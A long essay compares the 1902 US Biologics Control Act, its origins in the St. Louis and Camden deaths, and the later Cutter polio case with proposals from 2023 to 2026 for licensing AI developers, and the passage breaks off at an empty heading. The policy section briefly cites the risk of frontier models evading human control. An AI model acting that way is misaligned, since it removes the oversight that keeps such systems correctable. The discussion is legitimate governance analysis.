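# The Biologics Control Act of 1902 as a Precedent for Licensing AI Developers

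## The deaths of 1901 and the law of 1902

The Biologics Control Act, a United States law of July 1, 1902, required manufacturers to hold a federal licence to sell vaccines, antitoxins and similar medicines across state lines or in the District of Columbia. Congress passed it after 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus from a contaminated diphtheria medicine and a number of newly vaccinated people in Camden, New Jersey, also died of tetanus. The licence went to the manufacturing establishment, and the text of the Act did not require officials to approve each medicine before it went on sale.

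The 1902 vaccine law is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now face the same choice of what to regulate. They can license the company, approve each product, or regulate how people use it.

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of the company's own features, such as how much it spends each year on AI research. Model-based regulation applies to the product, so a particular AI model is covered if, for example, its training took more than a set amount of computing power. The strictest way to regulate a product is approval regulation, which keeps it off the market until a regulator has judged test evidence about it. Carpenter (2024), who examined whether this would suit the most advanced AI models, defines it as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. Use-based regulation puts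 duties on whoever applies a model to a task such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Its supporters argue that it leaves developers free to experiment, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports, while supporters of model-based rules reply that placing the burden on developers leaves users free.

The 1902 licence was an early measure similar to entity-based regulation. Its value as a precedent depends partly on what went wrong in 1901 and whether the law dealt with it.

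### Antitoxin from horses, vaccine from calves

Biologics are medicines made from living material. The two most important in 1901 were smallpox vaccine and diphtheria antitoxin. To make the vaccine, producers infected a calf with vaccinia, a mild relative of smallpox, and collected infectious matter from the blisters. By the mid-1870s, local doctors around the country had set up "vaccine farms" to do this.

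Antitoxin was newer and harder to make. Diphtheria bacteria secrete a toxin that damages the heart and nerves and causes a membrane to form in the throat, which can suffocate a child. A laboratory grew the bacteria, killed them and filtered them out, which left the toxin. Staff then injected a horse with rising doses of toxin over weeks or months, until its blood held large amounts of antitoxin, which neutralizes the toxin. They drew several litres of blood, let it clot, and bottled the clear serum that remained. To measure a batch's potency, they injected guinea pigs with toxin mixed with varying amounts of the serum and watched which animals survived.

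Antitoxin reduced deaths among diphtheria patients in Paris hospitals from 52 to 25 percent in trials that Émile Roux published in 1894, according to Parascandola's *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*. By early 1895 New York City's Board of Health was making antitoxin, and so was the Hygienic Laboratory, a small bacteriology laboratory inside the federal Public Health Service. Two companies, Parke, Davis & Co. (Parke-Davis) of Detroit and H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia, soon followed.

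### St. Louis

St. Louis began making its own antitoxin at about the same time, when a bottle cost $15, and gave it free to any physician who asked. A Philadelphia newspaper reported in 1901 that diphtheria had killed 35 percent of patients in St. Louis before the programme, and a little over 8 percent of those who received the city's antitoxin. The programme had little money. Amand Ravold, a part-time bacteriologist, kept the horses on the grounds of the city poorhouse and bled them with the help of a janitor, Henry Taylor.

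US Deadly Events' *1901 — Oct 19-Nov 7, Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin*, a compilation that quotes the newspaper and a 2014 article by Ross DeHovitz in *Pediatrics*, has enough detail to put the events in order. Ravold drew blood from a horse named Jim on August 24 and again on September 30. On October 2 Jim fell ill with tetanus, and the staff killed him. The September serum was supposed to be discarded, but when the August supply ran out, Taylor released some of it instead. Those bottles carried the August date, and nobody had first tested the serum on guinea pigs, the laboratory's usual safeguard.

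On October 26 a physician told the health department that two patients had developed tetanus after injections. The department recalled the remaining bottles of serum, but too late for most of those already injected. By November 7, thirteen children had died. One family lost all three of its children. The science writer Baker recounts in *Jim, the horse of death* that the eldest, Bessie, was six and had advanced diphtheria, and that the doctor had injected the younger two only as a precaution.

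The false date also confused the search for the cause. The Philadelphia newspaper traced the deaths to the August bleeding and suggested that Jim might have carried tetanus for more than five weeks without symptoms. The coroner's investigation came closer to the cause. *Health Officers Held Responsible* (1901), a newspaper report of the verdict, says a committee of bacteriologists concluded that the department had issued the September serum without proper tests. The coroner found the department negligent.

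A city inquiry opened in December. Ravold insisted that he and Taylor had disposed of the September serum. After the mayor had the chief of detectives question Taylor in private, Taylor changed his testimony and admitted releasing it. In February 1902 the inquiry found that Taylor had not fully understood the danger, and that Ravold had understood it but failed to make sure the serum was destroyed. It concluded that both should lose their posts. Because Taylor's admission came after private questioning, there is some doubt about how to divide the blame between the two men, but little about the serum.

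Parents elsewhere began to refuse antitoxin for their children, and in Chicago diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November 1901. This is weak evidence of how many children the scare killed, because it covers one month in one city and diphtheria tended to rise in autumn anyway. Doctors at the time still feared the refusals more than the contamination. W. R. Inge Dalton told a meeting in New York that December that distrust of the two medicines was a worse calamity than the deaths, and called for a "guaranteed purity" that physicians could vouch for to parents, according to *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902).

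### Camden

Smallpox had been spreading across the United States since the winter of 1898–99. By the autumn of 1901, demand for vaccine exceeded what manufacturers could produce carefully, and some of the doses that reached doctors were inactive or contaminated. In Camden, about eighty recently vaccinated people developed tetanus.

Accounts differ on how many of them died. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002), a short history by the historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now regulates biologics, reports that nine children died. The physician R. N. Willson, who analysed the cases in 1902, counted eleven deaths in Camden and eight more around Philadelphia. Junod attributes the deaths to contaminated vaccine without qualification, although no one proved this at the time.

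Camden's Board of Health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that tetanus had entered through the sore on the arm after the scab fell or rubbed off. Willson's study of 52 cases of tetanus after vaccination, the earliest from 1839, supported the board's conclusion. *Progress in Fevers* (1902), a digest of medical research, summarized the results. Repeated tests had found no tetanus bacilli or spores in the suspected vaccine. Nearly every patient had a large, deep ulcer, and the wound had been grossly neglected in every case where Willson could learn how the family had treated it. Several patients lived close to horses or stables, a common source of tetanus.

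Suspicion of the vaccine was reasonable but remained unproven. Almost all the vaccine used in Camden came from one company, Mulford, and the physician Joseph McFarland judged the cases of 1901 "out of all proportion" to anything doctors had seen before. Neglected sores were not new, so they don't explain well why so many cases occurred in one city in one season, even allowing for the rush to vaccinate. The clean test results prove little about doses that doctors had already used. Milton Rosenau, the director of the Hygienic Laboratory, then tested vaccine from several manufacturers and in February 1902 reported "immense numbers of bacteria" in it. His results did not identify the cause of the Camden deaths, but they made it hard to treat contaminated vaccine as one firm's problem.

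Other manufacturers saw the danger to their trade at once. Parke, Davis & Co. wrote to a medical journal to give its "positive assurance" that none of the people who had died in Camden, Cleveland and four other places had received its vaccine (*Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus*, 1902).

### Government manufacture or government inspection

A city had made the St. Louis serum, and a private company had made most of the Camden vaccine, so people who distrusted either kind of producer had a recent example. In the months that followed, people debated whether governments should make the medicines themselves or inspect and license the companies that made them.

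Public manufacture was a serious prospect. Health departments made antitoxin before any American company did. *The Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* argued in January 1902 that some commercial makers of vaccine were unscrupulous and that states and large cities should produce it in preference to them. Massachusetts already made antitoxin, and in June its Board of Health asked the legislature for permission to make vaccine too and distribute it free.

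The companies had been fighting government production of biologics for years. Articles in the medical and pharmaceutical press attacked "municipal socialism". More than four thousand doctors and druggists signed a petition asking New York City to stop producing biologics, and Mulford went to court several times to stop governments from making them. The federal government was a competitor too, because the Department of Agriculture gave away a vaccine against blackleg, a disease of cattle and sheep. Parke-Davis complained to James McMillan, a senator from its home state of Michigan. McMillan wrote to the department in 1899 that it "should no more distribute serum than it should distribute pitch-forks".

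A federal licence would help a company in that position by reassuring frightened parents and weakening the case for public production. Strict standards might also drive out small competitors.

### Who wanted the law

The older account credits doctors in the capital with the law. Junod writes that the Medical Society of the District of Columbia took the initiative, that the District's commissioners steered the bill through the committees, and that Congress did not consult the Public Health Service. Parascandola, a historian of the Public Health Service, also writes that the Society proposed the law, but says the Hygienic Laboratory cooperated.

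The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded instead that the large manufacturers initiated the Act. Later archival research supports much of this and adds that the Public Health Service quietly helped.

The bill's passage was unusual. John Spooner, one of four Republican senators who controlled the Senate's business, introduced it on April 4, 1902. Although its main subject was interstate commerce, it went to the Committee on the District of Columbia, whose chairman, McMillan, had taken up Parke-Davis's complaint. Both houses passed it in June, in the last weeks of the session, without hearings, floor debate or recorded votes. This Congress had little liking for regulating business, and the same Senate leaders held up a general food and drug law, which some industries opposed, until 1906.

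The timing also suggests that the Medical Society did not originate the bill, since it endorsed the bill twelve days after Spooner introduced it. Of the two physicians who secured the Society's endorsement, one had volunteered in the Hygienic Laboratory and the other was the District's health officer. The Society's statement mentioned St. Louis, where the city government was at fault, but not Camden, where a company was suspected.

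On August 9, 1902, a few weeks after the Act became law, Parke-Davis wrote to the Public Health Service to suggest what the rules should require. It proposed expert scientists and a veterinarian on the staff, sanitary buildings, examination of the animals, and rigid tests of purity and safety before release. "As you are perhaps aware," the company wrote, "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us." The opening phrase suggests that the company and the Service had discussed the matter before. The rest of the letter is equally consistent with wanting public confidence and wanting fewer competitors.

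None of this documents an agreement. The archives hold no Public Health Service papers on the making of the bill, and the supposed approach from Parke-Davis to McMillan, and from McMillan to Spooner, is inferred from who knew whom. The speed and silence of the bill's passage are weaker evidence than they seem, because a short, unopposed bill about dead children might have passed quickly in June even without an agreement. The Public Health Service's role is better supported. Its annual report for 1902 states that it had been considering such a bill and had freely advised the Medical Society, although Congress never formally sent it the bill for comment. This is consistent with Parascandola's account, and it shows how Junod could be right about formal consultation and still miss the informal advice. In 1917 one of the Service's officials recalled that the law had "substituted rather regulation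 than manufacture".

There is good evidence that the large companies welcomed the law, so Congress did not force the licence on an unwilling industry. The evidence that these companies initiated the law is only suggestive.

### What the Act required

U.S. Congress (1902) set out the scheme in eight short sections. The law covered any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" for preventing and curing human disease. "Virus" meant live infectious material, such as smallpox vaccine. The list followed French and Italian laws that the Public Health Service had published in translation that January.

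Section 1 made it unlawful to sell, barter or exchange these products in the District of Columbia, or to carry them across a state or national border for sale, unless they met two conditions. They had to come from an establishment with a current licence from the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department then included the Public Health Service. Each package also had to show the product's name, the maker's name, address and licence number, and a date after which the contents might no longer work. If the Secretary suspended or revoked a licence, dealers could keep selling stock the maker had already delivered, unless the Secretary notified them to stop.

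Section 2 prohibited false labels. Section 3 let Treasury officers enter and inspect establishments at reasonable hours, and section 4 required foreign makers to accept inspection as a condition of their licences. Section 4 also authorized a board of the surgeons general of the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service to write the rules, subject to the Secretary's approval. Spooner's original bill had left the rules to the Secretary, but the Medical Society had asked for a board. Anyone who broke the law faced a fine of up to $500, up to a year in prison, or both.

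Yearly licensing came with the first regulations, which took effect in August 1903, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). The word "annual" does not appear in the statute, though histories often describe the licence that way.

The Act set no standard of purity or potency and required no evidence that a medicine worked. The board could make rules for issuing, suspending and revoking "licenses for the maintenance of establishments", but it was unclear whether those rules could dictate how a company made its products. The text was also not entirely consistent about what the government was licensing. Sections 4 and 5 refer to licences for establishments, but section 1 calls for a licence to prepare "such virus, serum, toxin, antitoxin, or product", which an official could read as permission for particular medicines. Within a few years the Public Health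 Service was issuing licences product by product, over the industry's objections.

### Whether the Act would have reached St. Louis

Had the law been in force in the autumn of 1901, it probably would not have covered the serum. The licence requirement applied to products for sale, barter or exchange, and the serum was reportedly given away. US Deadly Events quotes the Philadelphia newspaper as stating that "no charge was made for the serum", and *Health Officers Held Responsible* also reports free distribution to physicians throughout the city. It is hard to see what the city received in exchange. A doctor might have charged a family for the visit, but the Attorney General's 1913 ruling on the Act suggests that this would not have counted as a sale. That ruling allowed a person to import an unlicensed biologic for use in his own practice because he did not intend to sell it.

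The second obstacle was that the city made the serum in Missouri for patients in St. Louis. Even if the city had charged for every bottle, section 1 would not have covered the sales, because they took place within one state. The power to inspect had the same limits, so a federal officer would have had no right under the Act to enter the stable at the poorhouse.

A prosecutor could have argued a violation only under section 2, and would probably have lost. That section forbade anyone to label a container of these products falsely, and it did not repeat section 1's words about sale or state lines, so serum from September 30 in a bottle marked August 24 looks like a plain violation. But the section refers to products "aforesaid", which most naturally means the products in the trade that section 1 describes. It was also doubtful in 1902 whether Congress could punish a false label on a free bottle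 that never left Missouri.

So the Act would almost certainly not have covered the St. Louis serum, the only one of the two cases in which investigators had established the cause. It fitted the Camden case much better, because Mulford made its vaccine in Pennsylvania and sold it in New Jersey. Under the Act, Mulford would have needed a licence and a dated label, and would have had to open its premises to inspectors.

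The danger in St. Louis ended when the city decided to stop making antitoxin, which left its doctors to buy from companies that the Act did cover. Even if the city had needed a licence, that might not have saved the children. An inspector could have objected to the part-time bacteriologist and the janitor, but the fatal mistake concerned a single batch, released within a few weeks after the horse was bled. Testing that batch on guinea pigs would very likely have exposed the mistake, but the Act did not require any batch to pass such a test.

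## How the licence worked and came to cover products, 1903 to 1997

The regulations of August 1903 mostly set out how a manufacturer could get or lose a licence. They contained almost nothing on how to make a vaccine or serum. FDA mentions one exception, a rule requiring a qualified scientist to supervise production.

### The licensing cycle

A manufacturer applied to the Public Health Service, and scientists from the Hygienic Laboratory inspected its premises and took samples to test. They sent a recommendation to a board of senior officers, which advised the Surgeon General, the head of the Service. The Treasury then issued the yearly licence.

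An inspector could find a dirty stable but could not detect a bad batch that left the plant months later, so the regulations required the Service to buy licensed products on the open market and test them for purity and potency. If a product failed, the Service notified the manufacturer, which had fifteen days to correct the fault or face suspension of its licence. After sixty days, the manufacturer could lose the licence altogether.

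Neither penalty took bad medicine off pharmacy shelves, so the Service relied on asking companies to recall it. It did this around 1905, when diphtheria antitoxin bought on the market turned out to be too weak. A 1919 rule added some pressure by allowing the Service to publish the batch numbers of a defective product if the company did not recall it.

Surgeon General Walter Wyman announced the first results in 1903. Inspectors had visited ten plants and recommended licensing six and refusing four. Two of the four then repaired the faults, and inspectors visited them again. Several other firms closed rather than submit to inspection. In all, eight American establishments received licences. The inspections clearly had consequences, but it is unclear from these figures whether the firms that closed had been making dangerous products or could not pay for improvements.

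Within a few years, officers of the Service reported far less bacterial contamination in smallpox vaccine. Before the Act, vaccination had often left people with arms too sore to work for days or weeks, and this became unusual. The main witnesses were Milton Rosenau and John Anderson, who helped run the programme and had reason to think well of it. They had no unlicensed American manufacturers to compare with the licensed ones, and producers might have learned to make cleaner vaccine anyway. Still, doctors and patients could see for themselves that arms were less sore. The law probably helped, although the effect of the licence is hard to separate from that of the product tests the Service soon added.

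### Powers the Act did not spell out

The first addition was a potency standard. Soon after the Act passed, antitoxin manufacturers and the American Pharmaceutical Association, which represented pharmacists, asked the Service for a standard diphtheria antitoxin. The Service began sending one out on April 1, 1905. Manufacturers could compare their own serum with it in guinea pig tests and label their bottles in common units. By 1917 the Service still had standards only for diphtheria and tetanus antitoxins, and a tentative one for typhoid vaccine.

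In 1906 the first federal rule on manufacture required companies to test every batch of smallpox vaccine for bacteria, with a special examination for tetanus. The rule addressed the suspicion left over from Camden. Broader manufacturing rules followed in 1909. The Act's authority for such rules was doubtful, but the Treasury's chief lawyer, the Solicitor, approved them on the ground that the Act "clearly implies" federal supervision of manufacture.

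The Service sought a firmer legal basis for these powers. A bill introduced at its request in 1914 would have made it a crime to sell a contaminated or dangerous biologic, even one from a licensed plant. It would also have authorized production rules and standards of purity and potency, and closed the import loophole that the Attorney General had recognized in 1913. The drug manufacturers' association opposed the bill, mainly because it believed the Service would be able to refuse licences for ineffective products and force companies to disclose trade secrets, but the bill contained nothing about effectiveness. The association eventually dropped its objections, and the House passed the bill in December 1916, but the Senate never took it up. By February 1917 the companies were treating the Service's practice as if Congress had enacted it, and their association told its members that the bill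 contained nothing serious for producers that was not already in "the present law".

Lot release, under which a manufacturer may sell a batch only after the government clears it, began with a wartime scare. In July 1917 the Surgeon General warned manufacturers that saboteurs might contaminate their products. George McCoy, the director of the Hygienic Laboratory, thought ordinary safeguards were enough to prevent sabotage. He was more worried about serums for meningitis, pneumonia and dysentery, because the companies' versions were not as good as the originals made by the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. He proposed compulsory federal testing of every batch of the three serums.

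He admitted that the Service might lack the legal power, and his superiors apparently turned him down for that reason. In December they approved a softer version, in which the Service asked manufacturers to send samples of each batch and hold the rest until it had cleared the samples. The manufacturers complied. The 1919 regulations let the Service require this, and by 1932 at the latest the requirement applied to every licensed biologic.

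McCoy's later opinion is some of the better evidence that batch testing worked, because he wanted to end it. In 1921 he told manufacturers that he "would very much like to discontinue it entirely", since it took money and staff away from research. But he remembered how poor the meningitis and pneumonia serums had been before the tests, and was reluctant to recommend a change.

The legal doubt returned after Congress replaced the 1902 Act with a new statute in 1944. The Service's lawyers concluded in 1945 that the new law allowed it to set standards but not to hold back every batch for approval, and the regulations of 1947 omitted lot release. The Service continued lot release anyway under a rule that let it demand samples. In 1954 it made 1,831 lot-release decisions, almost two-thirds of them based partly on its own tests. The General Counsel of the Service's parent department overruled the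 lawyers in 1960, and a regulation formally restored lot release the following year.

### From the maker to the product

Buyers could easily mistake the licence number on each package for a government endorsement. The number was valuable on a label when thousands of worthless patent medicines were on sale. Yet the Service doubted that it could refuse to license a product for being ineffective.

Two weeks before the first regulations took effect, a company applied for a licence for a "serum" made of mercury and urea, which it advertised as a cure for "blood poison". The Surgeon General considered the firm's business suspect and warned that a licence would help it. Since the Act covered establishments that propagated and prepared biologics, the Service argued that a firm that bought its ingredients from others did not qualify. The Solicitor agreed to the refusal but gave no legal theory of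 his own.

That argument would not work against a company that made its own serum. Licensing each product separately gave the Service more control over where the licence number appeared. Some early licences had covered whole classes of products. Parke-Davis and Mulford, for example, each held one for "vaccine virus, serums, and toxins". By fiscal year 1908, every licence named specific products, except those for bacterial vaccines (made from killed bacteria) and tuberculins (extracts of tuberculosis bacteria), which later did so too. The industry thought the practice illegal, and in 1914 its association argued that Congress had meant the Service "to license the laboratory rather than the product issued from the laboratory".

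A licence for a named product still did not show that the product worked. In 1909 the Hygienic Laboratory reviewed a kidney remedy made from blood from a goat's renal vein. Anderson doubted the theory behind it but recommended a licence because the Service had already licensed other serums of doubtful value. Many biologics were on sale under federal licence numbers, but an internal memorandum of 1916 listed only diphtheria antitoxin, tetanus antitoxin and smallpox vaccine as being of known value, and rabies and typhoid vaccines as probably so.

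The Service defended itself mainly by reading the Act narrowly, so that a doubtful product needed no licence and could not display a licence number. In 1907 it excluded a thyroid remedy made from sheep serum because patients swallowed it, although the Act did not mention how patients took a medicine. Two years later it excluded extracts of animal glands, which it considered mostly useless and mostly harmless. These products stayed on the market without federal inspection under the Act.

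When a product seemed dangerous, the Service could read the same words broadly. Some doctors had begun injecting rattlesnake venom to treat epilepsy after a snakebite reportedly stopped one patient's fits. In 1912 the Service ruled that venom needed no licence. It then bought samples, found bacteria in 39 percent of the solutions and in all the tablets sold for injection, and learned of several deaths. In 1913 it refused a company a licence for venom, and in 1914 it classified venom as a toxin under the Act, so it could now use product licences to ban medicines as well as to inspect their makers.

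The Service gradually began to consider evidence of effectiveness too when deciding on licences. In 1917 it indefinitely postponed an application for a typhus vaccine because the evidence was insufficient. When the company objected that the Act required no such evidence, the Service replied that it had only deferred the licence, not refused it. In 1919 the Surgeon General announced that new products needed evidence of effectiveness where it could be obtained. This left a large gap, because the Service would license a product it believed to be useless if only a controlled trial in patients could show whether it worked. A regulation of 1934 finally prohibited licences for new products without "satisfactory evidence" that they worked, although older products could still renew theirs. For new biologics this was close to approval regulation, 28 years before Congress required proof of effectiveness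 for new drugs in general.

During work on the 1944 statute, the Service proposed standards for safety, purity, potency and "efficaciousness". After discussions with the industry, the Service's parent agency asked the Senate to delete the last word, and the Senate did. The Service's lawyers took the deletion as proof that a company did not have to show that its product worked, and the 1947 regulations omitted the 1934 rule. The 1944 statute also settled the older dispute in the Service's favour by requiring both the establishment and its products to meet standards, and the 1947 regulations created separate licences for establishments and products.

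### The Cutter polio vaccine

Eight years later the double licence failed badly. Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by treating poliovirus with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone but still produced immunity. Time's *Cutter Verdict* (1955) explained that too much formaldehyde or too long a soak could make the vaccine useless, and too little could leave live virus.

In 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the vaccine, ran a large field trial and required every batch to pass safety tests in three laboratories: the manufacturer's, Salk's and the Public Health Service's. By March, two of the first six batches the Service tested had failed, and two more had failed the manufacturers' own tests. The Foundation delayed the trial and then used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly, to reduce variation.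 Cutter Laboratories had also made batches that passed, but the Foundation did not use them in the trial.

The trial's favourable results came out on April 12, 1955. The government licensed six manufacturers that day, including Cutter, and by the end of the next day the Public Health Service had released thirteen batches, four of them from Cutter. The Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes the basis for these decisions. Inspectors had visited every plant in the preceding nine months. Each manufacturer had submitted samples and a protocol, a detailed record of how it had made and tested a batch. The Service released most batches after reviewing the protocols. Before release, it had finished its own tests for live virus in laboratory-grown cells (tissue-culture tests) on about half of them and monkey tests on only six. The field trial's triple testing had ended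 just as the vaccine was about to go to millions of children.

On April 25 the Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter vaccine. Five more reports arrived from California the next day, and on April 27 Cutter recalled its vaccine at the Surgeon General's request. By late May, investigators had counted 69 polio cases, 59 of them paralytic, among roughly 409,000 people vaccinated with Cutter's product, a rate of 17 per 100,000 in a month. They had counted 44 cases, or fewer than 1 per 100,000, among nearly five million people who had received other companies' vaccine.

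Some polio would have occurred anyway, so the Service compared the number of cases with the rate in previous years. At that rate, it would have expected about 5 cases among the schoolchildren who received Cutter vaccine at the Foundation's clinics, and it found 35. The comparison is rough because polio rates vary widely from year to year, but other evidence also suggested that the vaccine was the cause. In 43 of 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. Cases also appeared among vaccinated children in parts of Idaho with no other polio. Parents and siblings of vaccinated children fell ill later, as they would if the children had brought the virus home.

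Later counts are higher. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases to the company's vaccine, and FDA counts more than 260 and traces the live virus to two batches. The National Archives, in its note on Eisenhower's *Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation* (1955), estimates that 200,000 people became infected, about 164 were paralysed and 10 died. Infections can far outnumber cases because most people who catch polio never become seriously ill.

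The failure occurred despite licences and inspections. The Foundation had invited companies with a record of making biologics, and federal inspectors had seen their plants. But the protocols covered only the batches a company wanted to sell, not those it had thrown away, so the Service could not see how often the process was going wrong. When investigators obtained the full records in May, they learned that live virus had often survived past the point where the treatment should have destroyed it. The tests for live virus were also less sensitive than everyone had assumed, and could miss a small amount, especially if a laboratory tested too small a sample.

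Four other companies had distributed vaccine under the same requirements without an outbreak on this scale, so something about Cutter's production evidently contributed to the outbreak. A court later ordered Cutter to compensate victims although it did not find the company negligent, according to *The Cutter Incident*, a web page hosted by the University of Southern California. A company's competence was also a poor guide to whether a particular batch was safe. The Service's inspectors praised the techniques and staff at Wyeth, another of the six manufacturers, even though one Wyeth batch had possibly caused a few cases.

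On May 7 the Surgeon General recommended a halt to polio vaccination, and the Service reviewed the manufacturers plant by plant. It began clearing vaccine again within a week. New requirements at the end of May called for more uniform sampling and more tests at two critical stages, including a test of vaccine from the final containers. Manufacturers had followed the earlier requirements, but these were only guides, and the Service now planned to make them binding regulations. It placed a scientist in each of the six plants and set up a national unit to track polio cases. It also moved biologics control from a research institute to a new Division of Biologics Standards with more staff.

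The Public Health Service argued that simply repeating a manufacturer's tests added little to safety, and that better tests during production would do more. Better tests were needed, but the claim about repeat testing deserves some scepticism. The Service had an interest in defending its decision to release batches mostly on the basis of paperwork, and its own laboratory had found failures in two of the first six trial batches.

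### One agency and one licence

After Cutter, the Division of Biologics Standards had stronger safety rules but still no clear authority to demand proof that a biologic worked. The drug law of 1962 required such proof for new drugs, which the FDA regulated. A House committee had removed a matching provision for biologics, and later bills to restore it failed. The Service's lawyers suggested in 1963 and again in 1969 that the Division could apply the drug law's requirement to new biologics. The Division resisted because it feared that if two agencies enforced the same law, someone would propose merging it into the FDA.

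The merger still took place in 1972, when the government transferred biologics to the FDA. The year before, an employee whose superiors had harassed him for years had accused the Division, which had been testing and releasing batches for decades, of mismanagement, including knowingly letting products of inadequate potency reach the public. Much of the Division's expertise moved to the FDA too. Harry Meyer, who had helped develop a rubella vaccine as a scientist at the Division, became director of the FDA's new Bureau of Biologics. One agency was now responsible for both laws, so the Division's reason for avoiding the drug law's effectiveness requirement no longer applied. The FDA today describes its work on biologics as ensuring both safety and efficacy.

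The two licences created in 1947 remained in use for 25 years after the transfer. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act replaced them with a single licence for each product, so establishments no longer needed a separate licence.

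## Proposals to license or regulate AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Proposals to license the most advanced AI began in 2023, twenty-six years after Congress ended the separate licence for establishments that made biologics. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Like Parke-Davis in 1902, OpenAI was a leading company asking for regulation that might also have kept out smaller rivals.

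### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examines options for regulating general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The paper, by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that such models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and copies can spread quickly.

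"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) called for safety standards, for developers to register and report to the government, and for some means of making them comply, such as licensing or an authority that penalizes violations. A deployment licence would allow a company to release a model, while a development licence would allow it to train one. A deployment licence alone would do nothing about a dangerous model stolen before its release. The paper also noted that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out.

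The proposal treated licences for development as only a possibility. It warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly, and it acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short legislative framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The proposed licence resembled the establishment licence of 1902 because it depended on how the company ran its operations.

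Later bills concentrated on models. S. 5616, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, along with certain computer chips and rented computing services. Blumenthal and Hawley also turned to models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers submit models above a set level of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

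### The difficulty with drug-style approval

Many people who wanted AI licences had the modern FDA in mind. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the agency, and Carson Ezell concluded that a simple application of approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly.

One problem with licensing AI models is defining the product. A drug company submits a fixed compound, but an AI developer can keep changing a model after release, and other companies can build it into their own products, so responsibility is spread among several companies. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to estimate how likely they are, which makes it hard to decide how much testing is enough. The harm from a model can also spread well beyond the people who chose to use it.

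Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval permanently. They thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these difficulties. They advised experimenting with rules and learning from the results before copying the FDA. Their advice leaves open what a government should regulate while it cannot yet judge the product reliably.

### The case for regulating the company

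*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that the law should cover large AI developers, whatever models they build. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

Their case starts from the weaknesses of model-based regulation, and their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications). Developers of those models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Nobody had shown that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations. The threshold was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Because computing gets cheaper,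 it would eventually have covered many ordinary models too, so legislators added a second condition, that the computing used for training cost at least $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use rough proxies, but they object that the training threshold was already failing. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also do better with more time and computing power to work on an answer, and a training threshold does not count either.

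The example is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a very capable model, but weaker evidence that the threshold would miss a dangerous one, since skill at coding and mathematics is only loosely connected to the harms SB 1047 addressed.

Training is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether to count the computing developers use to generate artificial training data with other models, and the computing spent on training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. Some models might eventually keep learning while people use them, in which case almost all computing could count as training. Two states could answer these questions differently, so one might cover a model that the other does not. Companies would have reason to keep models just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training records without making anyone safer.

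A law could instead apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem with this approach, because developers would have a reason not to look for the ability if finding it brought them under the law. Governments and the public rely heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so this could leave everyone knowing less about the models.

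### Risks outside any one model

Even with a perfect threshold, rules about how a company handles its models would not cover dangers that do not come from a particular model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

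Other risks come from combinations of models, people and software. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable model that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two might be dangerous together. Dozens of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them reaches the threshold. A company could also use a powerful model internally, to trade on financial markets for example, and the danger would depend partly on the staff and other software involved.

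These examples are hypothetical, but they make a strong case that some rules should apply to the company. A law would still need a way to choose which companies to cover. A government could first identify developers by the size of their models and then regulate their security and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this option and consider it a sensible intermediate step.

### A billion dollars a year

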